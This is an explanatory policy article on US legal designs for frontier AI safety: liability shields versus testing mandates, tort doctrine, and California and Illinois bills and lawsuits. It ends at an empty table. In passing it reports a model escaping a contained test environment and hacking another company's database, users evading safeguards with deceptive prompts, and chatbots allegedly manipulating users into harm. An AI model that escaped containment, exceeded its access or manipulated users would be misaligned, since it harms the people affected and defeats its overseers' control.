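# Liability protection for voluntary safety testing versus mandatory testing of frontier AI

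## What is the choice between a liability shield and a testing mandate?

Companies that train the most capable AI models can test them before release to find out whether they could help someone cause severe harm. US lawmakers have considered two ways of getting companies to do this. A liability shield, or conditional liability protection, gives a developer an advantage in court if it is sued over harm its model caused, provided it has met stated conditions such as testing the model or obtaining a certificate from an approved body. A testing mandate requires developers to test, audit or report on their models and penalises those that do not. California's legislature passed a mandate in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and considered a shield the following year.

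### Basic terms

A tort is a wrongful act or omission that harms another person or their property. Tort liability is the duty to pay for that harm, which the injured person enforces by suing. For example, a patient may be able to recover money from a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). Payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying can deter careless conduct. In the United States, most tort law is state law, which judges have developed case by case. State legislatures can change it, and Congress can displace it by federal statute, which is called preemption.

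AI companies can face tort suits without any new law. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability "always exists in the background, at least in principle", unless a statute removes it. A shield therefore takes legal claims away from people who might otherwise sue, though how much they lose depends on how strong those claims were.

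Most such claims rest on negligence, which means failure to take reasonable care. A motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and hits someone has probably been negligent. The claimant ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

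Under strict liability, a claimant must prove the injury and its cause but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour who owes you compensation if their pet tiger bites off your hand, even if they took reasonable precautions. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, and a version of it to sellers of defective products.

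A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually define the category by computing power, cost or revenue. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A dangerous capability test evaluates whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from its developer's control. Testers might have a model attack a simulated computer network and record how far it gets.

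### One company under each design

A hypothetical company, Tarn Systems, is about to release a new model that its engineers suspect is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A proper test would cost money and delay the launch, and the result might be unwelcome. Some months after release, a criminal uses the model to write malware that locks a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues Tarn. Lawyers call this third-party misuse, because the harm comes from a user's deliberate act.

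With no new law in place, Tarn may skip the test. Skipping it carries some risk, because courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Running it is also risky, because a report showing that the model could write such software would help the hospital prove that Tarn had foreseen the harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a later article that the threat of suits can be expected to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and that no adjustment of the liability rules could adequately cure this defect. This discouragement is also the best reason to consider a shield, which makes having run the test help the developer in court instead of hurting it.

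Under conditional liability protection, Tarn may choose to submit its model to the required tests. If it meets the conditions, it gains protection against the hospital's claim. If it declines, it pays no fine but can still be sued as usual. The protection is worth about as much as the expected losses it prevents. If Tarn thinks it has a 2% chance of losing a $100 million case, and the shield would defeat that case completely, the shield is worth $2 million. On these figures alone, Tarn would pay $1 million for testing and certification but not $3 million. A company that expects few lawsuits, or expects to win them, has little reason to take part.

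Under a direct testing mandate, Tarn must test before release, whatever it thinks of its chances in court. If it doesn't, a public official can act against it, possibly before anyone is hurt, depending on the statute. The mandate also affects the hospital's case. Van der Merwe et al. explain that courts often treat breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, so a company that skipped a required test would face both a penalty and a weaker defence. Complying would not fully protect Tarn, because courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

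### How strong a shield can be

Legislators can write liability protections of very different strengths, which are easiest to compare by what the hospital would have to prove.

The mildest form is a rebuttable presumption of due care, which means the court assumes that Tarn was careful until the evidence shows otherwise. California has two general kinds of presumption. Under the weaker one, set out in Public.law's *Evidence Code section 604*, the assumption holds only until the other side introduces evidence that would support the opposite finding. The judge or jury then weighs the evidence without regard to the presumption. Under the stronger one, set out in LegalFix's *Section 606* (2019), the other side must prove that the presumed fact is untrue.

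On paper, either kind of presumption would change little in an ordinary negligence case, because the hospital already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the court of it. The presumption may still have some practical effect, since jurors may take a certificate from an approved body as a sign of care, and the weaker kind leaves them free to do so. A legislature could also write a tougher presumption, for instance by requiring unusually convincing proof of carelessness. In a strict liability case, a presumption of due care would not help Tarn, because the company's care would not be at issue.

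An affirmative defence is much stronger. The hospital proves duty, breach, injury and causation as before. Tarn then tries to prove a separate fact, such as that it held a valid certificate when the harm occurred. USLegal's *Civil Procedure Affirmative Defenses Law and Legal Definition* explains that the defendant must prove such a defence and forfeits it by failing to raise it in time. If Tarn succeeds, it wins even though the hospital has shown that Tarn was careless. The hospital's remaining option is to attack the defence itself, perhaps by showing that Tarn altered the model after certification.

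Immunity bars the claim even if the hospital can prove that Tarn was careless. The best-known American example is Section 230, a federal provision that protects website owners from liability for what their users post. To proceed, the hospital would have to show that the immunity does not apply, either because Tarn never met its conditions or because the harm lies outside its scope. A judge can often settle that question early and spare Tarn a trial.

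Immunity and an affirmative defence can both defeat a claim that the hospital would otherwise win. They differ mainly in who has to prove what and when, but people use the labels loosely. When SB 813, California's 2025 shield bill, had its first hearing, Senate Judiciary Committee staff called the bill's protection "civil immunity" in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), while the law firm Pillsbury described it as an affirmative defence.

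### Voluntary testing, outside checking and the right to sue

A legislature can decide separately whether a developer may decline to test, who checks the result, and whether injured people can still sue, but people arguing over the two designs often treat these as one question.

The mandate that California's legislature passed in 2024 required developers to test their own models and have a private auditor review their compliance every year. It left injured people's existing rights to sue intact. A typical shield instead makes testing voluntary, relies on a private certifier and restricts lawsuits. A legislature could also combine the two by requiring testing and protecting companies that comply; van der Merwe and colleagues accept that lawmakers are entitled to do this, but urge caution. It could leave testing voluntary and reward it with something other than legal protection, such as preference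 in government contracts. If it does nothing, testing is voluntary, nobody outside the company has to check it, and the hospital can sue.

These questions are separate, so an argument about one may not settle the others. Someone who believes that private specialists will keep up with the technology better than a government agency has a reason to let private bodies do the checking, but not to restrict lawsuits, since a mandate can also rely on private auditors. Similarly, the objection that a shield leaves victims without compensation is an argument against the shield, not against voluntary testing.

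### Why the choice became live in 2025

The 2024 mandate was Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. The bill initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them. Under the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

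The bill set a very high threshold for critical harm, such as mass casualties caused by weapons of mass destruction, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Tarn's hospital lost $100 million, so it would probably fall short of that threshold and have to rely on an ordinary tort suit.

The state's Attorney General could enforce the testing duties by seeking damages, court orders and civil penalties. A penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. These penalties applied where a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Developers got no liability shield in return for meeting these duties. The quality of a developer's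 safety protocol, and how faithfully the developer had followed it, were "relevant but not conclusive" to whether it had taken reasonable care. Wiener stressed at a hearing, according to a transcript CalMatters published, that developers would not need a licence or the government's permission to release a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener, however, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He did not object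 in the message to private lawsuits or to testing as such, so it left the choice between a shield and a mandate open. Wiener replied that companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left developers under no binding restrictions from American policymakers (Office of Senator Wiener).

Legislators proposed narrower bills in 2025. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the change partly to the fight over SB 1047, whose provisions on developer liability were among its most controversial. Wiener's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focused more on requiring developers to publish their safety practices, and SB 813 offered protection in court in exchange for certification.

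Congress, meanwhile, came close to stopping states from deciding the question themselves. Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in their budget bill, and a later version tied it to $42 billion in federal broadband funds, which states could have lost by enforcing their own AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta had made the measure a top priority and that White House technology advisers backed it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year compromise with exemptions for certain state laws, but the deal collapsed during the voting session and Blackburn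 joined the effort to remove the provision, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

The vote left state legislatures free to choose either design, but the campaign for preemption continued. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In late November 2026, members of the House were still rewriting a bill that would limit what states could require of frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

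## What could a frontier developer be sued for without any new law?

Tarn's 2% chance of losing to the hospital was an invented figure, and nobody can yet supply a real one. It depends on how courts would apply ordinary tort law to a frontier developer, and few courts have had to do that. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, found that developers already face considerable exposure to liability, particularly if they neglect rigorous safety procedures. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

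### A negligence suit, step by step

Suppose a user gets around the safeguards on Tarn's model with deceptive prompts and uses it to break into a city waterworks' control system. The chemical dosing goes wrong and 400 people fall seriously ill. The attacker has no money, so the victims sue Tarn.

Tarn's first argument would be that it owed these people no duty. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, and RAND concluded that this duty covers AI developers by default. The duty is harder to establish here because a criminal directly caused the harm. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing if it was reasonably foreseeable. Some courts require more in practice, and others refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable wrongdoing. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers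 have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences, even though some unlicensed customers will predictably crash. States have disagreed about gun sellers, and RAND thinks they may disagree about AI as well.

A frontier developer would struggle to claim that it had never imagined such an attack, because leading companies publicly discuss these dangers and take precautions against them. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Tarn could answer that no one had ever attacked a waterworks this way, and novelty does carry some weight. Some in the industry want a broader exemption. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should attach to particular applications of a technology and not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan considers the idea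 that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible, but he leaves open how far their duty should extend.

If the court finds a duty, the victims have to show that Tarn was careless. The attacker's success doesn't prove carelessness, because reasonable safeguards sometimes fail. A jury would compare Tarn's conduct with what other developers do. RAND lists the precautions that might come up: testing for dangerous capabilities, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, protecting the model from theft, and releasing it in a way that makes the safeguards hard to strip out. Skipping a test counts heavily against Tarn when most of its competitors run it, so if enough companies test voluntarily, they can raise the legal standard for the whole industry without a statute.

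Causation may be Tarn's best defense, because the victims must tie the harm to a particular precaution that it failed to take, as Weil noted in the magazine Noema. Tarn could argue that this attacker would have got past a stronger safeguard or switched to a rival's model. It could also argue that the attacker's deliberate crime broke the causal chain between Tarn's conduct and the injuries. In most courts that second argument depends on foreseeability, so the evidence that established a duty would also help the victims here.

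Finally, claimants must show a kind of loss that negligence law covers. The 400 people who fell ill can claim for their injuries. A restaurant that lost a month's trade because the taps were off has lost only money, and negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Even people with good claims may not collect in full, since Tarn can pay only what it has. Many suits would probably settle before a verdict, because trials are costly and risky for companies and their insurers.

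### Is the model a defective product?

The victims could also argue that the model was a defective product, which would shift attention from Tarn's conduct to the model itself. A manufacturer is liable for some defects however careful it was, as when a car leaves the factory with a cracked brake. Courts judge design defects differently. Under one common test, a design is defective if a feasible alternative would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. Under another, it is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

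None of this helps the victims unless a model counts as a product and not a service. Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved that question for software in general. Even if courts decided that models are products, product liability depends on a company selling or distributing something, so it would not cover a model stolen from Tarn or one that Tarn used only inside the company.

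A model can also be very dangerous without being defective. Tarn's engineers deliberately made its model good at finding software flaws, and security teams may value it for that. The victims would have a stronger argument that the safeguards were defective, but they would then have to show that better safeguards were available at a reasonable cost, which is close to what a negligence claim would require.

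### Was releasing it an abnormally dangerous activity?

If a court treated the release as an abnormally dangerous activity, Tarn's precautions would no longer matter. This theory would help the victims most, but it is also the most likely to fail under current law. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who carry out a dangerous activity, not to those who sell the means to do it. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, a 1985 case about a gun maker, Oregon's highest court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse of the product. Under the American Law Institute's most recent restatement of the rule, an activity in common use cannot qualify. As more companies release models with dangerous capabilities, developers will find it easier to argue that such releases are common.

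Unlike a gun shop, which loses control of a gun when the customer leaves, a developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch what users do and cut them off. That gives the victims a stronger argument that Tarn was careless, though a court may still require them to prove it.

Some scholars, including Weil, think strict liability should apply to the most dangerous AI capabilities regardless of current doctrine. Ramakrishnan disagrees, partly because he doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. He compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code and one that finds them only in simple code. These models differ in how much risk they create, which negligence law already takes into account. He also points out that defenders may need the same capabilities as attackers, so a rule that ignored the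 benefits to defenders could discourage useful releases. A legislature could adopt strict liability despite these objections, but courts are less likely to do so on their own.

### What courts have decided so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first case in which a court considered whether an AI system is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's chatbot app, Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that she treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions" within it. The defendants had also argued that the chatbot's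 output was protected speech, but according to Futurism, Conway said they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech.

The ruling carries limited legal weight. Other judges don't have to follow it, and Conway was deciding only a motion to dismiss. At that stage, The Dispatch explains, a judge asks only whether the claimant could win if all her allegations were true. In January 2026, before any jury could hear the evidence, the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought early wins like this one might prove to be "false hope" for claimants.

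*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed by a teenage boy's parents in San Francisco in August 2025, makes similar allegations about ChatGPT. Claimants filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on a single day that November. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had coached her to stop taking her medication before she died. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported that their case joined a coordinated group of product claims over the same model. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) described three more suits, two of them from people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. *Raine* had not settled the product question when Ramakrishnan wrote his article, which covers events up to July 2026.

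These suits are little help with the waterworks case, because the person harmed was the user and the claimants blame the chatbot's own conduct, not a crime by someone else. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help Tarn's victims with one part of their case, but it wouldn't settle whether a developer owes any duty to strangers whom a user decides to attack.

Two groups of cases about mass shootings come closer. Survivors and bereaved families are suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over an attack at Florida State University in April 2025. One widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it (Capriel, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, 2026). OpenAI says that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone. It also argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a product (Field,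 *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The claimants amended their suits, and in late November 2026 OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

The other group concerns Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. The claimants allege that about eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They say an internal safety team wanted to tell the police, but company leaders overruled it and closed the account, and the shooter then opened another. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported these allegations and OpenAI's denial that its leaders fail to prioritise safety. Chief executive Sam Altman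 has publicly apologised for not reporting the account. British Columbia has also sued, seeking the cost of a new school, among other things, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

In September, OpenAI asked the California federal court to dismiss dozens of these suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November, it argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

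Even a clear ruling in either group might not settle Tarn's case. The Tumbler Ridge claims rest on what OpenAI allegedly knew about one particular user, and Tarn may have known nothing about its attacker. If liability depends on such knowledge, companies have a reason to monitor their users less, unless courts treat a failure to monitor as careless in itself. The Florida cases depend less on what the company knew, but OpenAI's argument there is about passing on facts, and Tarn's model carried out the break-in. The public record shows no case of anyone using a model to commit biological terrorism, so courts have not yet considered the worst cases that lawmakers have in mind.

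### Can a developer blame the model?

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, and the state's labour federation supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

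The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. The prohibition would barely weaken Tarn's defense in the waterworks case, because Tarn's main arguments are about the attacker, not the model.

The statute matters more when nobody misused the model. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. A developer sued in California over an incident like that could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. In practice the two defences may be nearly the same, and judges will have to decide how to distinguish them.

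### What the uncertainty is worth

The open questions make a large difference to Tarn's expected loss, as some invented odds illustrate. Suppose the 400 victims claim $2 million each, or $800 million in all. If there is a 40% chance that the court finds a duty, then a 20% chance that the jury finds carelessness, then a 30% chance that it finds causation, the victims win 2.4% of the time and Tarn's expected loss is about $19 million before legal costs. If the chances are instead 90%, 60% and 70%, the victims win about 38% of the time and the expected loss is about $302 million. A shield that defeated the claims would be worth nearly sixteen times as much to Tarn in the second case. No court decision so far rules out either set of odds.

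It is fairly clear that a developer can be liable if its own carelessness directly injures someone, and that being an AI company does not exempt it. It is much less clear whether a developer must protect strangers from criminal users, or whether a model counts as a product.

Supporters of a liability shield can point to the higher figure and the difficulty of planning around it. RAND accepts that uncertainty about the law could make some developers too cautious. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that cracks were emerging in the practical protection software makers have enjoyed, and Goldman thought claimants' lawyers could destroy the AI industry.

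Some critics argue that current law imposes too little liability. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil objects that it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. Some legislators share the concern, and a Rhode Island bill would apply something close to strict liability, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. RAND also warns that uncertainty about liability could lead some developers to ignore the legal risk altogether.

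Supporters of a liability shield who say that existing liability threatens the industry imply that victims' claims are valuable, so they can't consistently call giving up those claims a small concession.

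## What protection was offered to developers, and in return for what?

In 2025 and 2026, a policy writer, a US senator and an Illinois state senator each proposed barring some of victims' claims against AI developers in return for safety work. The proposals covered different claims and required very different amounts of work. Neither senator's bill became law. The policy writer's plan was a paper for legislators to draw on, and California's SB 813 shared much of its design.

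### Private certifiers and misuse claims

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asked the most of developers. He was then a fellow at the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, and OpenAI hired him the following year, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

Under his plan, a legislature, ideally Congress, would create a government commission to license private verification organisations. These would write technical standards for safety and security, certify the developers that met them, and audit each one every year. A developer could stay out and remain under ordinary tort law. If it opted in, it would get a safe harbour, meaning complete protection against tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

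The certificate would cover the whole company, including models it used only internally. Ball reasons that developers update their models almost weekly, so rules tied to one model would soon be out of date. Tarn would not need a new certificate for each release, but an auditor who came only once a year might miss a lot.

Ball deliberately leaves the content of the standards to the verification organisations. His examples of worthwhile safeguards include making models harder to trick, monitoring users for illicit requests, and giving the government early access for national security tests, but he makes none of them compulsory. Tarn might have to run the software-flaw test it would rather avoid, or might find a verification organisation that doesn't require it.

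Ball anticipated that developers would shop around for the most lenient organisation, so he proposed making them share the consequences. Suppose Tarn and a rival both choose a lax one, and the rival's model causes a major harm. The commission could revoke the organisation's licence, and both developers would lose their protection, even if Tarn's own safety work was sound. Ball admits that this is a "blunt instrument" and means it only for serious misconduct. A commission might hesitate to use it if revoking one licence would expose half the industry to lawsuits. A statute would also have to settle whether Tarn could then be sued over harm that happened while its certificate was valid.

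The verification organisations would need technical experts, many of whom would come from the AI companies and might still own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, or capping the proportion of such people on staff. The commission would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and members appointed by the president and Congress. It would judge applicants on technical ability and would have no general power to write rules.

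The verification organisation could also withdraw protection from a developer that failed to meet the standards, and protection would not apply where the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is carelessness well beyond an ordinary lapse. If a Tarn engineer misread a test result and the company released a dangerous model by mistake, the waterworks victims would probably have no claim. They could probably sue if managers read a correct result showing that the model could break into water systems and released it without further safeguards.

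Much of Tarn's legal exposure would remain. The safe harbour covers only tort claims, so Tarn could still face suits under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes. It also covers only misuse by others, so Tarn could still be sued if a model escaped from internal testing and defrauded people. It is less clear whether the safe harbour would cover suits over users who died after long conversations with chatbots. The claimants blame the chatbot, but a company could reply that the user had broken its rules, so a statute would need to define misuse carefully.

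Ball draws the line at misuse because he regards AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, though a power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire. He adds that negligence law depends on what a company could reasonably have foreseen, and that almost anything people do is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells spring water that gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers went on to do, he argues, the "cognition industry" would not last long.

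The spring example exaggerates what a negligence claim could do, because victims must also point to a precaution that the company failed to take. The water seller had no precaution to take, whereas a developer can often refuse requests and close accounts.

The comparison with phone and power companies also supports a mandate at least as well as it supports an opt-in scheme. Ball acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and says they are protected because statutes and regulation deal with the harms better than lawsuits. Tarn could opt out of Ball's scheme by giving up the protection, but phone and power companies can't opt out of their regulation.

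### Weaker versions of the same bargain

Ball outlines two fallbacks for legislators who want to give developers less protection. The first would limit the safe harbour to harm below a fixed ceiling, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the ceiling, a certified developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of due care or no protection. The second would give the developer only the presumption, but for every tort claim, including claims over its own use of its models. Ball expects that some companies might then decline to take part, which seems likely because a presumption changes little in an ordinary negligence case.

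A $500 million ceiling would protect Tarn from the hospital's $100 million claim. The waterworks victims' $800 million claim would exceed the ceiling if legislators counted injuries as well as property, and the victims could then sue, with or without a presumption against them.

The safe harbour is meant to avoid a trial, so someone would have to measure the harm before one. Ball notes the difficulty and suggests that the statute name a neutral third party to make the estimate. In the version that offers no protection above the ceiling, Tarn would owe nothing for a $499 million harm but could owe the full amount for a $501 million one. The two sides would therefore probably fight over the estimate as hard as they would over a verdict.

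Legislators would also have to decide what counts as one incident. Elsewhere in the paper, Ball imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If each victim lost $60,000, the losses would total $600 million. That would exceed the ceiling and leave the developer exposed if the frauds counted as one incident, but each fraud counted separately would fall far below it.

### Immunity for errors in professional use

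Ball preferred a federal law because developers would otherwise be protected in only some states. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal liability shield in June 2025, but for a different kind of harm. U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, covered errors that an AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. If a doctor prescribed the wrong dose because of a model's error, the patient could still sue the doctor but not the developer.

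To qualify, the developer had to publish a model card and a model specification before release. The card describes training data sources, evaluation methods, known limitations and measures against errors, and it had to be at least as rigorous as competitors' cards. The specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including those that users don't normally see. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety and it justified the redaction in writing. It also had to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and suitable uses.

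Nobody would check any of this in advance, though a patient's lawyer could later argue that the card fell short of the standard. The immunity did not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The developer had 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed the deadline, it lost immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

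These protections would not help Tarn against claims by the hospital or the waterworks victims, because the attackers were not professionals serving clients. Lummis introduced the bill on 12 June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee the same day. The bill had a start date of 1 December 2025, but Congress did not enact it by then.

### Published reports and "critical harms"

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it published two documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

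One document was a safety and security protocol, which the developer had to follow before releasing the model. It had to summarise how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would count as dangerous, what the developer did to reduce the risk, and how the developer protected the model from theft. The other was a transparency report, published at release, that summarised the results of those tests and the steps the developer took in response.

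Cunningham's bill did not prescribe a test or a minimum standard, so a developer could write a protocol that was easy to follow. The protocol had to state "whether and how" the developer used outside assessors, so the developer could use none. Like Lummis, Cunningham let developers black out trade secrets, but he also let them remove other proprietary information and did not require a justification.

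A developer could sometimes qualify without taking these steps. It did not have to publish anything for a new model if it could not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement with a US federal agency. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" safety law.

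Only the federal agreement was likely to lead to someone outside the company examining the model. The agreement had to give the agency access for research and help it evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the model did not have to pass the evaluations. The developer had to certify to the state's Attorney General that it had signed such an agreement. A false certificate would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, also noted that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plan. A judge would probably have been the first outsider to examine whether the developer had followed its protocol, and only after a disaster.

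#### What counted as a critical harm

A harm had to involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct of its own, "with no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime if a person did it.

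The hospital's losses were too small for the shield to apply, so it could have sued Tarn as usual. The waterworks attack made 400 people seriously ill, which easily met the threshold, but Tarn's protection would have depended on how the attacker used the model. If he directed the break-in step by step, that was meaningful human intervention, and Tarn had no shield unless a court accepted that tampering with the water supply was the use of a chemical weapon, a term the bill left undefined. If he typed one instruction and the model did the rest, Tarn could have claimed the shield. Tarn would therefore have been better protected from lawsuits the more its model had done alone. California legislators had just taken the opposite view by barring the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

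The definition would also have covered a model that escaped from its developer and attacked other companies' computers, if the damage reached $1 billion. Ball explicitly leaves the developer exposed to liability in that case, because no user misused the model.

#### Carelessness and recklessness

The bill would have protected a developer that was merely careless, even very careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness was not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove intent where AI was involved. Her comparison probably makes the change look somewhat larger than it was, because without the bill victims would realistically have had a negligence claim, not a strict liability claim. Negligence would still have been much easier to prove than recklessness.

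Recklessness usually means knowingly running a serious and unjustified risk, so the victims would have needed evidence of what Tarn knew, and the best evidence would have been its own test results. A developer that wrote a minimal protocol and tested little would have had less to disclose, leaving its victims with less evidence. A certifier with its own standards, as in Ball's scheme, could at least refuse to certify a company that had avoided looking for risks.

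The bill did not specify whether the developer had to prove that it was not reckless or the victims had to prove that it was. A developer that used the European or federal route was deemed to have complied with the whole subsection that set the shield's conditions, including the exclusion for recklessness. A defendant could therefore have argued that signing a federal agreement protected it even if it had been reckless. A court would probably have rejected that reading, but victims would have had to litigate it.

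#### What happened to the bill

SB 3444 was still in committee in mid-July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The Senate had extended the bill's committee deadline three times between March and May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill in April, but in written testimony from mid-May, quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), the company wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee.

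By then Cunningham was leading a package of eight other AI bills (CBS News, *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*). One of them, SB 315, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 3444 had not required any outside check. Governor JB Pritzker had signed SB 315 by 6 July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

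### The terms side by side

| | Ball's framework (April 2025) | RISE Act (June 2025) | Illinois SB 3444 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
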